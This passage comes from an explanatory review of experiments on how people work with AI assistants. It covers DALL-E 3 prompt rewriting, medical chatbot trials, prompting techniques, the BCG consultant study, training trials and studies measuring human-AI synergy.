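If users have to learn how to write for each model, software could perhaps adapt their prompts for them. By default, DALL-E 3 had GPT-4 reword each prompt, usually adding detail, before the image model received it. Jahani and colleagues gave this version to a further group of participants without telling them about the rewriting. For the main DALL-E 3 group, they added a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged, which prevented most but not all of the rewriting.

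The group with rewriting beat the DALL-E 2 users by only 0.0069, so the feature removed 58 per cent of the gain from the better model (95 per cent interval 40 to 76). This lead was slightly smaller than the 0.0084 gain from replaying the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. Rewriting therefore reduced the gain by about as much as the users' adaptation had added.

The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. GPT-4 received only the participant's words, not the target image, so any detail it added was a guess. Adding a vase might improve a picture for someone who just wants an attractive room, but it makes a copy of a room without a vase less accurate. The result comes from a 2023 system and a task in which added details hurt, so it is weak evidence against automatic rewriting in general. It does show that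 software can't recover what the user left out by rewording the prompt.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Unlike someone copying a picture, who can see everything she has to describe, a patient often doesn't know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written cases and asked them to imagine being the patient. The ten cases ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what was relevant.

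They then chose where to seek care, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from that list.

The trial, which ran from August to October 2024, randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service. The trial therefore compares chatbots with ordinary web searches rather than with no help.

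The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full text of the cases. They identified a relevant one 94.9 per cent of the time on average. But people using the same models managed this in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did worse than the controls, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. (If a third of chatbot users succeeded, for example, odds that much higher would mean that about 47 per cent of the controls did.)

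The groups did not clearly differ in how often they correctly judged where to seek care. About 43 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 20 per cent for random guesses. The models did less well on this task even on their own, at 56.3 per cent, so accuracy had less room to fall when people used them.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models mentioned, so readers can estimate how much went wrong before the model answered and how much afterwards.

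| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the full case, but only about 69 per cent of the time in conversation with users. Users named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least another 34 because users left it out of their answers. Since the marking did not penalise wrong guesses, users would have scored about twice as well if they had listed everything the model mentioned.

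Some of the first loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several users mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One user deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it.

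The models also made mistakes. Some replies focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In the most worrying example, two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

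The larger loss came after the model had answered, mostly because users did not choose well among its suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Saying that users ignored the AI's advice is slightly misleading, since most of the individual suggestions were wrong and a sensible user had to ignore some of them. The Kenyan business owners seem to have had the same difficulty with a mixture of good and bad suggestions.

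Participants were paid £2.25 to read about an invented illness, whereas someone in real pain might persist for longer or panic. All three models are also well behind current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

They have good reason for this caution. When they replaced the human participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far above the human rate. Simulated patients and people also had trouble with different cases. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could easily conclude that it was ready for the public.

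### Assistants that ask for what is missing

Doctors ask patients questions rather than rely on them to volunteer the right facts. If an assistant did the same, less would depend on the user's first message.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested whether newer models do this. In July 2026 they sent vague opening messages from four invented patients to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an OpenAI model that approximates ChatGPT. One patient wrote that she was throwing up and that it was "maybe food poisoning". She mentioned only later that she had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, which can be life-threatening. In nine of the twelve conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or regular medicines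 in its first reply, although these facts changed the diagnosis.

The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions. The risk is therefore greatest for patients who don't realise anything serious is wrong, and they are also the least likely to mention the crucial fact. The study used four scripted cases and no real users, so it cannot show how often patients would come to harm.

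A casual remark can also skew the answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Hua and colleagues' account of the study, the service recommended care within a day or two for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its recommendation was much more likely to change if family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were toward less urgent care.

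*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained to ask for missing details. In the study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this assistant and the ordinary model, in random order. The trained assistant asked clarifying questions in 87.7 per cent of its first replies, against 8.0 per cent for the ordinary one. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for future use. Nobody checked whether the answers were medically correct, so the study shows that people will accept clarifying questions, but not that the questions lead to better decisions.

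The version of the assistant used in an earlier round of interviews buried its questions in long answers, and only one of ten participants directly answered any of them. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. For the larger trial, Sayres and colleagues put the questions in the main column and the current answer in a separate one, so the layout, as well as the questions, may have contributed to the improvement in ratings.

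### Politeness, personas and "think step by step"

Much popular advice on prompting is about wording rather than content. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested some of this advice on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025). They asked each of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions 100 times with every version of the prompt. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

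Saying "please" rather than giving an order made little difference on average. The only clear effect was with GPT-4o-mini, where the share of questions it got right in most of its attempts was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please". GPT-4o did slightly better with the order, but that could be chance. Wording sometimes mattered much more on single questions. One phrasing raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. Bean and colleagues' two haemorrhage patients may have met the same kind of instability. Users can't exploit it because they can't know in advance which phrasing will suit their question.

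Later tests of politeness have had mixed results. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that ChatGPT-4o scored 84.8 per cent with very rude prompts and 80.8 per cent with very polite ones, a difference of two questions out of 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on a wider range of subjects. Rudeness tended to lower their scores, but the effect was clear only in a few humanities tasks and largely faded when all the subjects were combined. Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, rated the quality of written responses instead of marking answers right or wrong. Polite prompts improved the ratings by up to 11 per cent, though not in every language or with every model. Tone may therefore matter a little for prose, but there is no good reason to expect it to help anyone get facts.

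Telling the model that it is an expert can make it less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that such personas lowered scores on multiple-choice questions in every subject group. They helped with some open-ended tasks, including writing and extracting information, but hurt coding.

#### Why asking for reasoning now adds little

"Let's think step by step" has the best record of these phrases, because models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning before answering. But newer models often do this without being told. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much the phrase still helps. They gave mathematics problems to Qwen4-Max, a leading Chinese model, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, and compared three conditions.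 In one they added the phrase, in another they asked for only the final answer, and in the third they began the answer themselves and cut the model off after a few words, so that it could not write out its reasoning.

The phrase raised accuracy by 16.0 percentage points over the forced short answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers the model gave when asked not to show its working. The second gain was smaller because the model answered at length anyway on 79 per cent of the problems. If the phrase could help only with the remaining 21 per cent, we would expect a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7.

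Written reasoning is therefore still valuable, but users no longer have to ask for it. Even 2.7 points may overstate what an ordinary user would gain, since few people tell a model to show no working. When Ariel and colleagues left out that instruction, 29 smaller models answered at length on essentially every question in a school mathematics set. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that step-by-step instructions can conflict with the way a reasoning model would otherwise approach a problem, so the phrase might occasionally do harm.

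The change has varied by model. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer versions of three families of models on 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its code worse, while Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from worked examples. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Advice in a prompting guide can become out of date when a new version of a model replaces the one it was written for.

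### Information and instructions

Prompts help most reliably when they tell the model something it could not otherwise know. Rudyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Khojah and colleagues tried every combination of five additions to programming prompts. Adding a pair of examples of the desired input and output clearly produced more correct code, as did adding the function's signature, which specifies what the function takes in. A persona and a request to think step by step had no significant effect. Listing the software packages the function could use didn't make the code more correct, so extra information was not always useful.

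Clear instructions on how to do a task can also matter a lot. When Wharton researchers removed a sentence specifying the answer format, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right in most attempts hardly changed, so the sentence made the model more consistent rather than more knowledgeable.

Hua and colleagues got a larger effect by telling the medical models to ask the most urgent questions before giving any advice. Conversations that opened with premature self-care advice fell from nine in twelve to none. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply. The patient had diabetes and could have said so in a few words if she had known it mattered.

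## Consultants at BCG: what training in prompting did

In 2023, researchers tested whether guidance on prompting helped consultants work with AI, in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Consultants who received the guidance did slightly better than those who had the AI alone on a task that suited the AI, but they seem to have done worse on a case designed to mislead it.

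*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment. The journal version came out in March 2026, but the results first appeared in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' working paper of September 2023. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

### Three groups and two tasks

The "jagged technological frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. AI can improve a consultant's work on one task and worsen it on another that looks equally hard. The boundary moves whenever a better model comes out, so users have to keep relearning where it is.

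The researchers chose one task within GPT-4's abilities and one beyond them. About half the consultants were given the first, which was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They answered 18 questions that ranged from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 produced useful answers to such questions from simple prompts.

The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers revised the case until GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. A consultant could therefore supply everything and still get a wrong answer, whereas the medical chatbots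 in Bean and colleagues' trial often failed because users had left something out.

All the consultants first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting. The overview included videos and documents that explained and illustrated effective ways to use the tool. The results could affect the consultants' bonuses. Those in the bottom 5 per cent lost a form of recognition that counts towards bonuses, and supervisors of those in the top 20 per cent heard how well the consultants had performed.

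| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe launch: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

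### The task that suited GPT-4

GPT-4 alone raised the quality of the shoe answers by 29.9 per cent, and GPT-4 with the overview by 33.9 per cent. The overview therefore contributed only about an eighth of the trained group's total gain. This difference is unlikely to be chance in the main analysis (p = 0.014), but the evidence was weaker when shoe design specialists marked the answers again (p between 0.049 and 0.070). The overview made no clear difference to how many questions people completed or how fast they worked. Some summaries of Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study give a quality gain of 40 per cent, which is higher than the published average of about 32.

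Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the initial task gained more from GPT-4 than those in the top half, but both groups gained a lot. The results were similar for the support agents and the Argentine participants, who could also do well by using the AI's output largely unchanged.

### The case that misled GPT-4

Without AI, 84 per cent of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 71 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the overview. The share who were correct was 19 percentage points lower in the two AI groups combined than in the group without AI, a relative fall of about 23 per cent. The abstract gives the percentage-point difference as "19% less likely".

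There is strong evidence that AI did harm here, but weaker evidence that the overview made things worse. The gap between the two AI groups has a p-value of 0.08 to 0.10, depending on the analysis, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent interval from 22 percentage points worse to 1 point better with the overview. We can be fairly confident that the overview did not protect people from the model's mistake. It probably added to the harm, but this is unproven.

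Graders who did not know the right answer marked each recommendation for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Both AI groups scored higher than the consultants without AI, even among people who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were written would have concluded that the AI had helped.

### Why training might increase reliance

A course in prompting mainly teaches people to specify a task, but the brand case also required them to check the answer against the interviews. People can get much better at specifying tasks without getting better at checking answers. They may even check less if the course makes the tool seem more capable or leads to fuller answers that look finished.

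The time spent on the case fits this explanation. Consultants with the overview spent nearly five minutes less than those with GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. They had little reason to hurry, because BCG does not count time spent when it evaluates work delivered on schedule, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues modelled the experiment's incentives on that system. The trained consultants may have stopped early because they thought they had the answer.

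If we assume that everyone who adopted GPT-4's answer was wrong, and that everyone else was right as often as the consultants without AI, then roughly 16 per cent of the consultants with GPT-4 alone adopted its answer, compared with roughly 29 per cent of those who also had the overview.

But the same results could arise even if both groups relied on the model equally, because the trained group's prompts might have drawn out a wrong answer more consistently. Saving time doesn't prove carelessness either, since people who know a tool well should work faster with it. The main results don't directly measure how much anyone trusted or copied the model in this case. They also give little evidence that training made wrong answers more persuasive, since the two AI groups' persuasiveness scores did not clearly differ among the 105 people who chose the wrong brand.

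The task is also only one case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. The experiment shows that ordinary consulting work includes such tasks, but not how common they are, which an employer would need to know to decide whether the training was worthwhile. A current model might well get this case right, and people would then have to watch for mistakes elsewhere.

In a later summary, Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute recommends training people to exercise judgement rather than outsource it. The advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test such training.

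### Later trials of training

Few randomised trials since then have measured how training affects the quality of people's work, and most of those have used students. In the most encouraging one, *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. Some students had no AI, some could use a language model if they wished, and others had the same option plus about ten minutes of training.

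The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26 to 41 per cent. It also raised marks by 0.27 grade points compared with untrained access, or about a third of a letter grade (p = 0.027). Access without training did not improve marks. Chen and Bao estimate that the training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, rather than by making existing users better at it, but stress that this breakdown is very uncertain.

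If the training had helped only the extra 15 per cent of students who took up the model, they would have had to gain an average of 1.8 grade points (0.27 divided by 0.15), or about two letter grades. It seems more likely that the training also helped other students, or that the true overall effect is smaller than 0.27.

At BCG, 97.6 per cent of the consultants with access used the AI at least once, so the overview could hardly have worked by persuading people to try it. This may partly explain why the two trials differ. Ten minutes of training can be valuable when most people ignore a useful tool, but can do much less when everyone already uses it.

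#### A workplace trial with heavy dropout

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with two groups, totalling 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In training, one group learned about Copilot's interface, its capabilities and basic prompting. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" or a smart intern instead of a search engine, and practised refining its answers over several messages. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, such as privacy and job losses.

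An AI model marked the responses out of 20. The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The test was too easy to reveal much, as 68 per cent of all responses got full marks. The researchers therefore added an unplanned comparison of the share of perfect scores, which was 77 per cent in the thought-partner group and 62 per cent in the standard group.

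However, of the 194 people who started in each group, only 87 in the thought-partner group and 123 in the standard group submitted a response. Counting everyone who started, 35 per cent of the thought-partner group produced a perfect response, against 39 per cent of the standard group, so the apparent advantage disappears.

The training may not have caused the dropout. The thought-partner group did everything in the afternoon and the standard group in the morning. Before this exercise, the afternoon group had also done a frustrating one in pairs, in which they had to discuss a plan on a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Many pairs could not connect. Those who finished scored about 5 points lower out of 22 than pairs who worked however they liked, although part of that gap reflects the AI marker's tendency to give longer documents higher scores. Prescribing how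 people work with an assistant can evidently backfire when the procedure is cumbersome.

The afternoon group's attitude to experimenting with AI improved more during the training. But they had started in a worse mood after the failed exercise, and Farach and colleagues think they were probably just recovering.

#### Confidence and results

Two studies of programming students suggest that training raises confidence more readily than it improves results. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson with guided practice on 55 students. The lesson raised their confidence in prompting by about 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. Their performance on programming tasks also improved more than the control group's, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The trial may have been too small to detect a useful effect.

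*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) followed students for six weeks after brief instruction in using AI to learn programming. The instruction increased their confidence, and those whose prompting improved most tended to gain the most confidence, so the added confidence was not entirely misplaced. But final exam results did not differ between the groups. Given the study's size, a difference of more than 7.6 percentage points is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

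Guidance has had larger effects on learning in some trials. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering with an assistant and a structured prompting framework, with the assistant alone, or with lecture slides only. On a later test without AI, students who had used the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, while those who had used the assistant alone scored 0.09 above it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), concept maps also made students' results less uneven. However, students who learn more from an assistant do not necessarily produce better work with it.

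Two registered trials may provide better evidence from workplaces. In *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025) registered a trial of a short online course for owners of very small businesses in Chile. The course teaches marketing, record-keeping and other business practices through examples of prompting, and the trial will measure both business performance and use of AI. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) describes a trial at a global bank that runs until June 2027. It will test whether training helps staff use their access to AI to perform better in a relationship-based job. Neither registration includes results.

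### Feedback and practice

The BCG consultants had no chance to find out where GPT-4 went wrong, because they saw its answer to only one brand case and nobody told them the correct answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments share this limitation and therefore underestimate how well people could work with AI.

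They reanalysed 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected in 2024, on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. They measured "synergy", the performance of a person and an AI together minus that of whichever does better alone. This is a demanding standard. If a person alone gets 60 per cent of cases right, the AI alone 80 per cent and the two together 75 per cent, synergy is negative even though the AI has helped the person a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that synergy was negative on average.

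The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The table shows Berger and colleagues' estimates of synergy in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Conditions included | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
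| Those where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest result is that people did badly when the AI explained its answers and they never learned whether those answers were right. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to have seen some of the AI's mistakes to know when to trust it less. The BCG consultants were in much the same position, because GPT-4 readily gives reasons for whatever it recommends.

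The evidence for feedback is weaker than the evidence against unchecked explanations. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with zero, and the estimate with both feedback and explanations rests on only 24 of the 370 results. No study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

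Researchers have even less evidence on the effects of practice. Most studies report only average performance across a session, which hides any improvement during it. In three studies with more detailed data, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This suggests that practice without feedback may not help much.

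Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. Support agents get it within minutes, but a consultant who recommends the wrong brand may not find out for years, if ever. An employer could instead train people on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the assistant gets wrong, but none of the trials above tested this.

### What training participants does to an estimate

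Many experiments train everyone who gets the AI, and this affects what their results mean. If access to an assistant affects only those who use it, then

$$\text{effect of access} = \text{share who use it} \times \text{average effect on users}.$$

Training can change how many people use AI or how well they use it. In the law exam, it raised the share of students who used the model by more than half. At BCG, almost everyone used the AI anyway, so the prompting overview could matter only by changing how well they used it.

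*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. All 60 students had training in GPT-4 before they started, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. Participants in a trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble got an hour of training, according to Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail*. Neither study can show how much the training contributed, because neither had an untrained group that also had the AI.

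Estimates from trials with trained participants apply best to workplaces that offer similar training, and many do not. In a BCG survey cited by Imas, only 36 per cent of workers felt properly trained to use AI. An employer who only buys subscriptions could see much smaller gains than those in the trials, mostly because fewer people would use the tool.

Training in prompting raised the estimated benefit of AI at BCG on the shoe task, but it also seems to have raised the estimated harm on the brand case. The study's best-known figure for that harm, 19 percentage points, is an average of two groups. The drop was 13.9 points for consultants who were only given GPT-4 and 24.5 points for those who were also trained in prompting it.

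## Puzzle-solvers and engineering students: is working well with AI a separate ability?

Most of the trials above sorted people by how well they worked without AI, or by their experience or education, and then compared their gains. If working well with AI is a separate ability, two people who do equally well alone could get very different results from the same assistant, and a study that measured only their unaided performance could not explain why.

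Evidence on whether working well with AI is a separate ability comes from three studies of people solving puzzles with and without AI, students preparing for an exam with ChatGPT, and developers learning a new programming library.

### Puzzles alone and with an assistant

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed ChatBench, a data set that Chang and colleagues had collected from 667 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, first three alone and then nine with an assistant, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. The assistant was randomly assigned and was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta. Working alone, people answered 55.5 per cent of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent.

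Some participants had harder questions than others, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Their model is:

$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1)=\begin{cases}\text{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i-\beta_j) & \text{alone}\\[4pt] \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\kappa_i-(\beta_j+\gamma_j)\big) & \text{with AI}\end{cases}$$

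The left-hand side is the probability that person $i$ answers question $j$ correctly. Person $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ when working alone and $\kappa_i$ when working with AI. Question $j$ has difficulty $\beta_j$ for someone working alone, and $\gamma_j$ is the change in difficulty when an assistant is available. The function $\text{logit}^{-1}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability, so a person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly.

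Suppose two people both have a solo ability of 0.5 and face a question with a difficulty of 0.5. Alone, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. An assistant lowers the difficulty to zero for both. One person's ability with AI is 1.5 and the other's is 0.75, so their chances rise to 82 and 68 per cent, gains of 32 and 18 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but a difference of 0.75 is about one standard deviation of ability with AI in the study, so gaps like this would be common.

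On average, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama raised them by 16. In the 2025 version of the study, Riedl and Weidmann put these gains at 29 and 23 points, and their project page still gives the older figures. The two models scored 32 points apart alone, but the people using them scored only about six points apart.

Everyone worked alone first, so practice could have inflated the gains. But some participants answered a second set of questions alone before they got the assistant, and they did slightly worse on it than on the first, probably because they were tired.

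### How separate the two abilities are

Riedl and Weidmann found that a model with two abilities per person predicted unseen answers better than one with a single ability. This is weaker evidence for a separate skill than it may seem, because a model that gave a single ability equal weight with and without AI would also predict badly if that ability mattered less with AI. Solo ability did matter less, with an extra unit of it worth only 0.46 units when people had an assistant.

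The correlation between the two abilities is more informative. The main estimate is 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.54. If both abilities follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of the people in the top half when working alone would also be in the top half when working with AI, compared with 50 per cent if the abilities were unrelated.

However, three questions provide very little information about anyone's solo ability. The uncertainty about a typical person's ability was about as large as the spread between people, so Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.64 (interval 0.48 to 0.79). At that correlation, 72 per cent of people in the top half when working alone would also be in the top half when working with AI.

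Even two tests of the same ability rarely correlate perfectly. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the two sets of solo questions as separate tests, the abilities they measured correlated at 0.82 (interval 0.61 to 0.98). Solo performance therefore seems to predict performance with AI less well than it predicts other solo performance, but the intervals overlap. The evidence supports treating skill with AI as a partly separate ability. Riedl and Weidmann call it "largely independent", which fits their main estimate but not their estimate from the participants they measured best.

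People also performed more alike when they had an assistant. The researchers say that AI compressed the skill gap by 59 per cent, but that is the fall in variance, which is calculated from squared differences. The standard deviation fell by about 35 per cent. Weaker solvers gained most, much as less educated participants did in Cruces and colleagues' experiment, though stronger solvers had less room to improve.

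### Copying, deferring and judging

Someone could look skilled with AI just by copying the answers of an accurate model. To test for this, Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions they counted as unsolvable by the AI alone, meaning that the model got them right in half of its attempts or fewer. People with an assistant still did better on these questions than their solo results would predict, but they could still have copied some correct answers from the model.

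There is better evidence from participants who had to give their own answer before they consulted the assistant. In 1,395 cases, either the person or the AI was right and the other was wrong. Suppose someone goes with the AI 60 per cent of the time, whoever is right. She will adopt 60 per cent of the AI's correct answers and keep 40 per cent of her own, which adds up to 100 per cent. The total is the same for anyone who defers at a fixed rate. In the data it was 147 per cent, so people could to some extent tell who was right. (The researchers judged whether the AI was right from its usual accuracy on the question, but a more conservative calculation gives similar results.)

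People were far from perfect at this. According to the fitted statistical model, working with GPT-4o would turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about 9 per cent of questions, even though GPT-4o would have been right by itself in most of those cases. As in the medical chatbot trial, access to an accurate AI model did not ensure that people answered correctly.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's recommendation, often with an explanation, but could not discuss it with the AI. On all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its recommendations did worse than people working alone, by an average of 11 to 14 points depending on the task. They also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, and on two of the three tasks this varied nearly as much as their judgement did. A single score for working with AI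 therefore mixes skill with willingness to defer, because a person who always defers looks skilled when the AI is usually right and unskilled when it is often wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann found that the part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their solo ability helped slightly more on questions the AI tended to get right. They conclude that stronger models will make this part more valuable. Jahani and colleagues' theory instead implies that a better model narrows the gap between users. The new evidence does not settle the disagreement, because it mostly compares questions rather than generations of models.

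### Inferring what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people who work well with AI may do so because they are good at theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. This ability predicts how well people work in human teams.

GPT-4.1 read each participant's prompts and rated them from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. Participants could get a higher rating by explaining how much they already knew, asking the assistant to justify an answer or pointing out a possible mistake. Greetings and thanks also raised it. Typing search-engine keywords lowered the rating, as did writing "answer this question" without including the question.

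This rating predicted people's accuracy more strongly when they had AI (0.65 on the model's ability scale, interval 0.02 to 1.26) than when they worked alone (0.40, interval −0.16 to 0.99). The first relationship is only just distinguishable from zero, and the second could be due to chance. The rating also correlated at 0.22 with the part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their solo ability. This accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, too little to support the project page's claim that being good at using AI is about theory of mind.

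The same person's rating varied from question to question, and when their prompts scored above their own average, the assistant's replies also tended to be better. A fixed trait, such as education or general experience with AI, cannot explain this. But GPT-4.1 rated both the prompts and the replies, and much of what it rewarded is simply good prompting. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified prompt could get a better reply whether or not the user had thought about what the AI knew.

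It is also hard to judge what someone was thinking from what they typed, and anyone rating expertise from transcripts will have the same problem. Riedl and Weidmann paid 32 people to rate a sample of 120 conversations. Individual raters agreed with each other very little (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their averaged ratings were much more reliable and agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's (0.42).

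### Students who studied with ChatGPT

Anand and Idan make the strongest claim that interaction skill matters more than conventional ability. For their experiment, they recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, and asked them to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. They randomly assigned students to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resources, such as textbooks, videos and classmates, except language models.

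Everyone then took a 28-question exam on the topic, with a one-page sheet of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent of the available marks and the other group 48 per cent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Anand and Idan call this a productivity lift of about 17 per cent, but the study measured exam marks after a fixed minimum period of study, not how much work the students could do with ChatGPT.

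Neither grades (p = 0.59) nor scores on an exam before the study period (p = 0.2) clearly predicted who gained more from ChatGPT. Skill in prompting an assistant and in filtering and verifying its output, which the researchers called "AI Interaction Competence", did predict larger gains (p < 0.05). Beginners benefited especially, but only if they had this skill.

#### Problems with the measure and the sample

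The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured this competence. The methods section says students assessed it themselves in a survey. The results section says they did not, and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour, but describes no task in which students demonstrated it.

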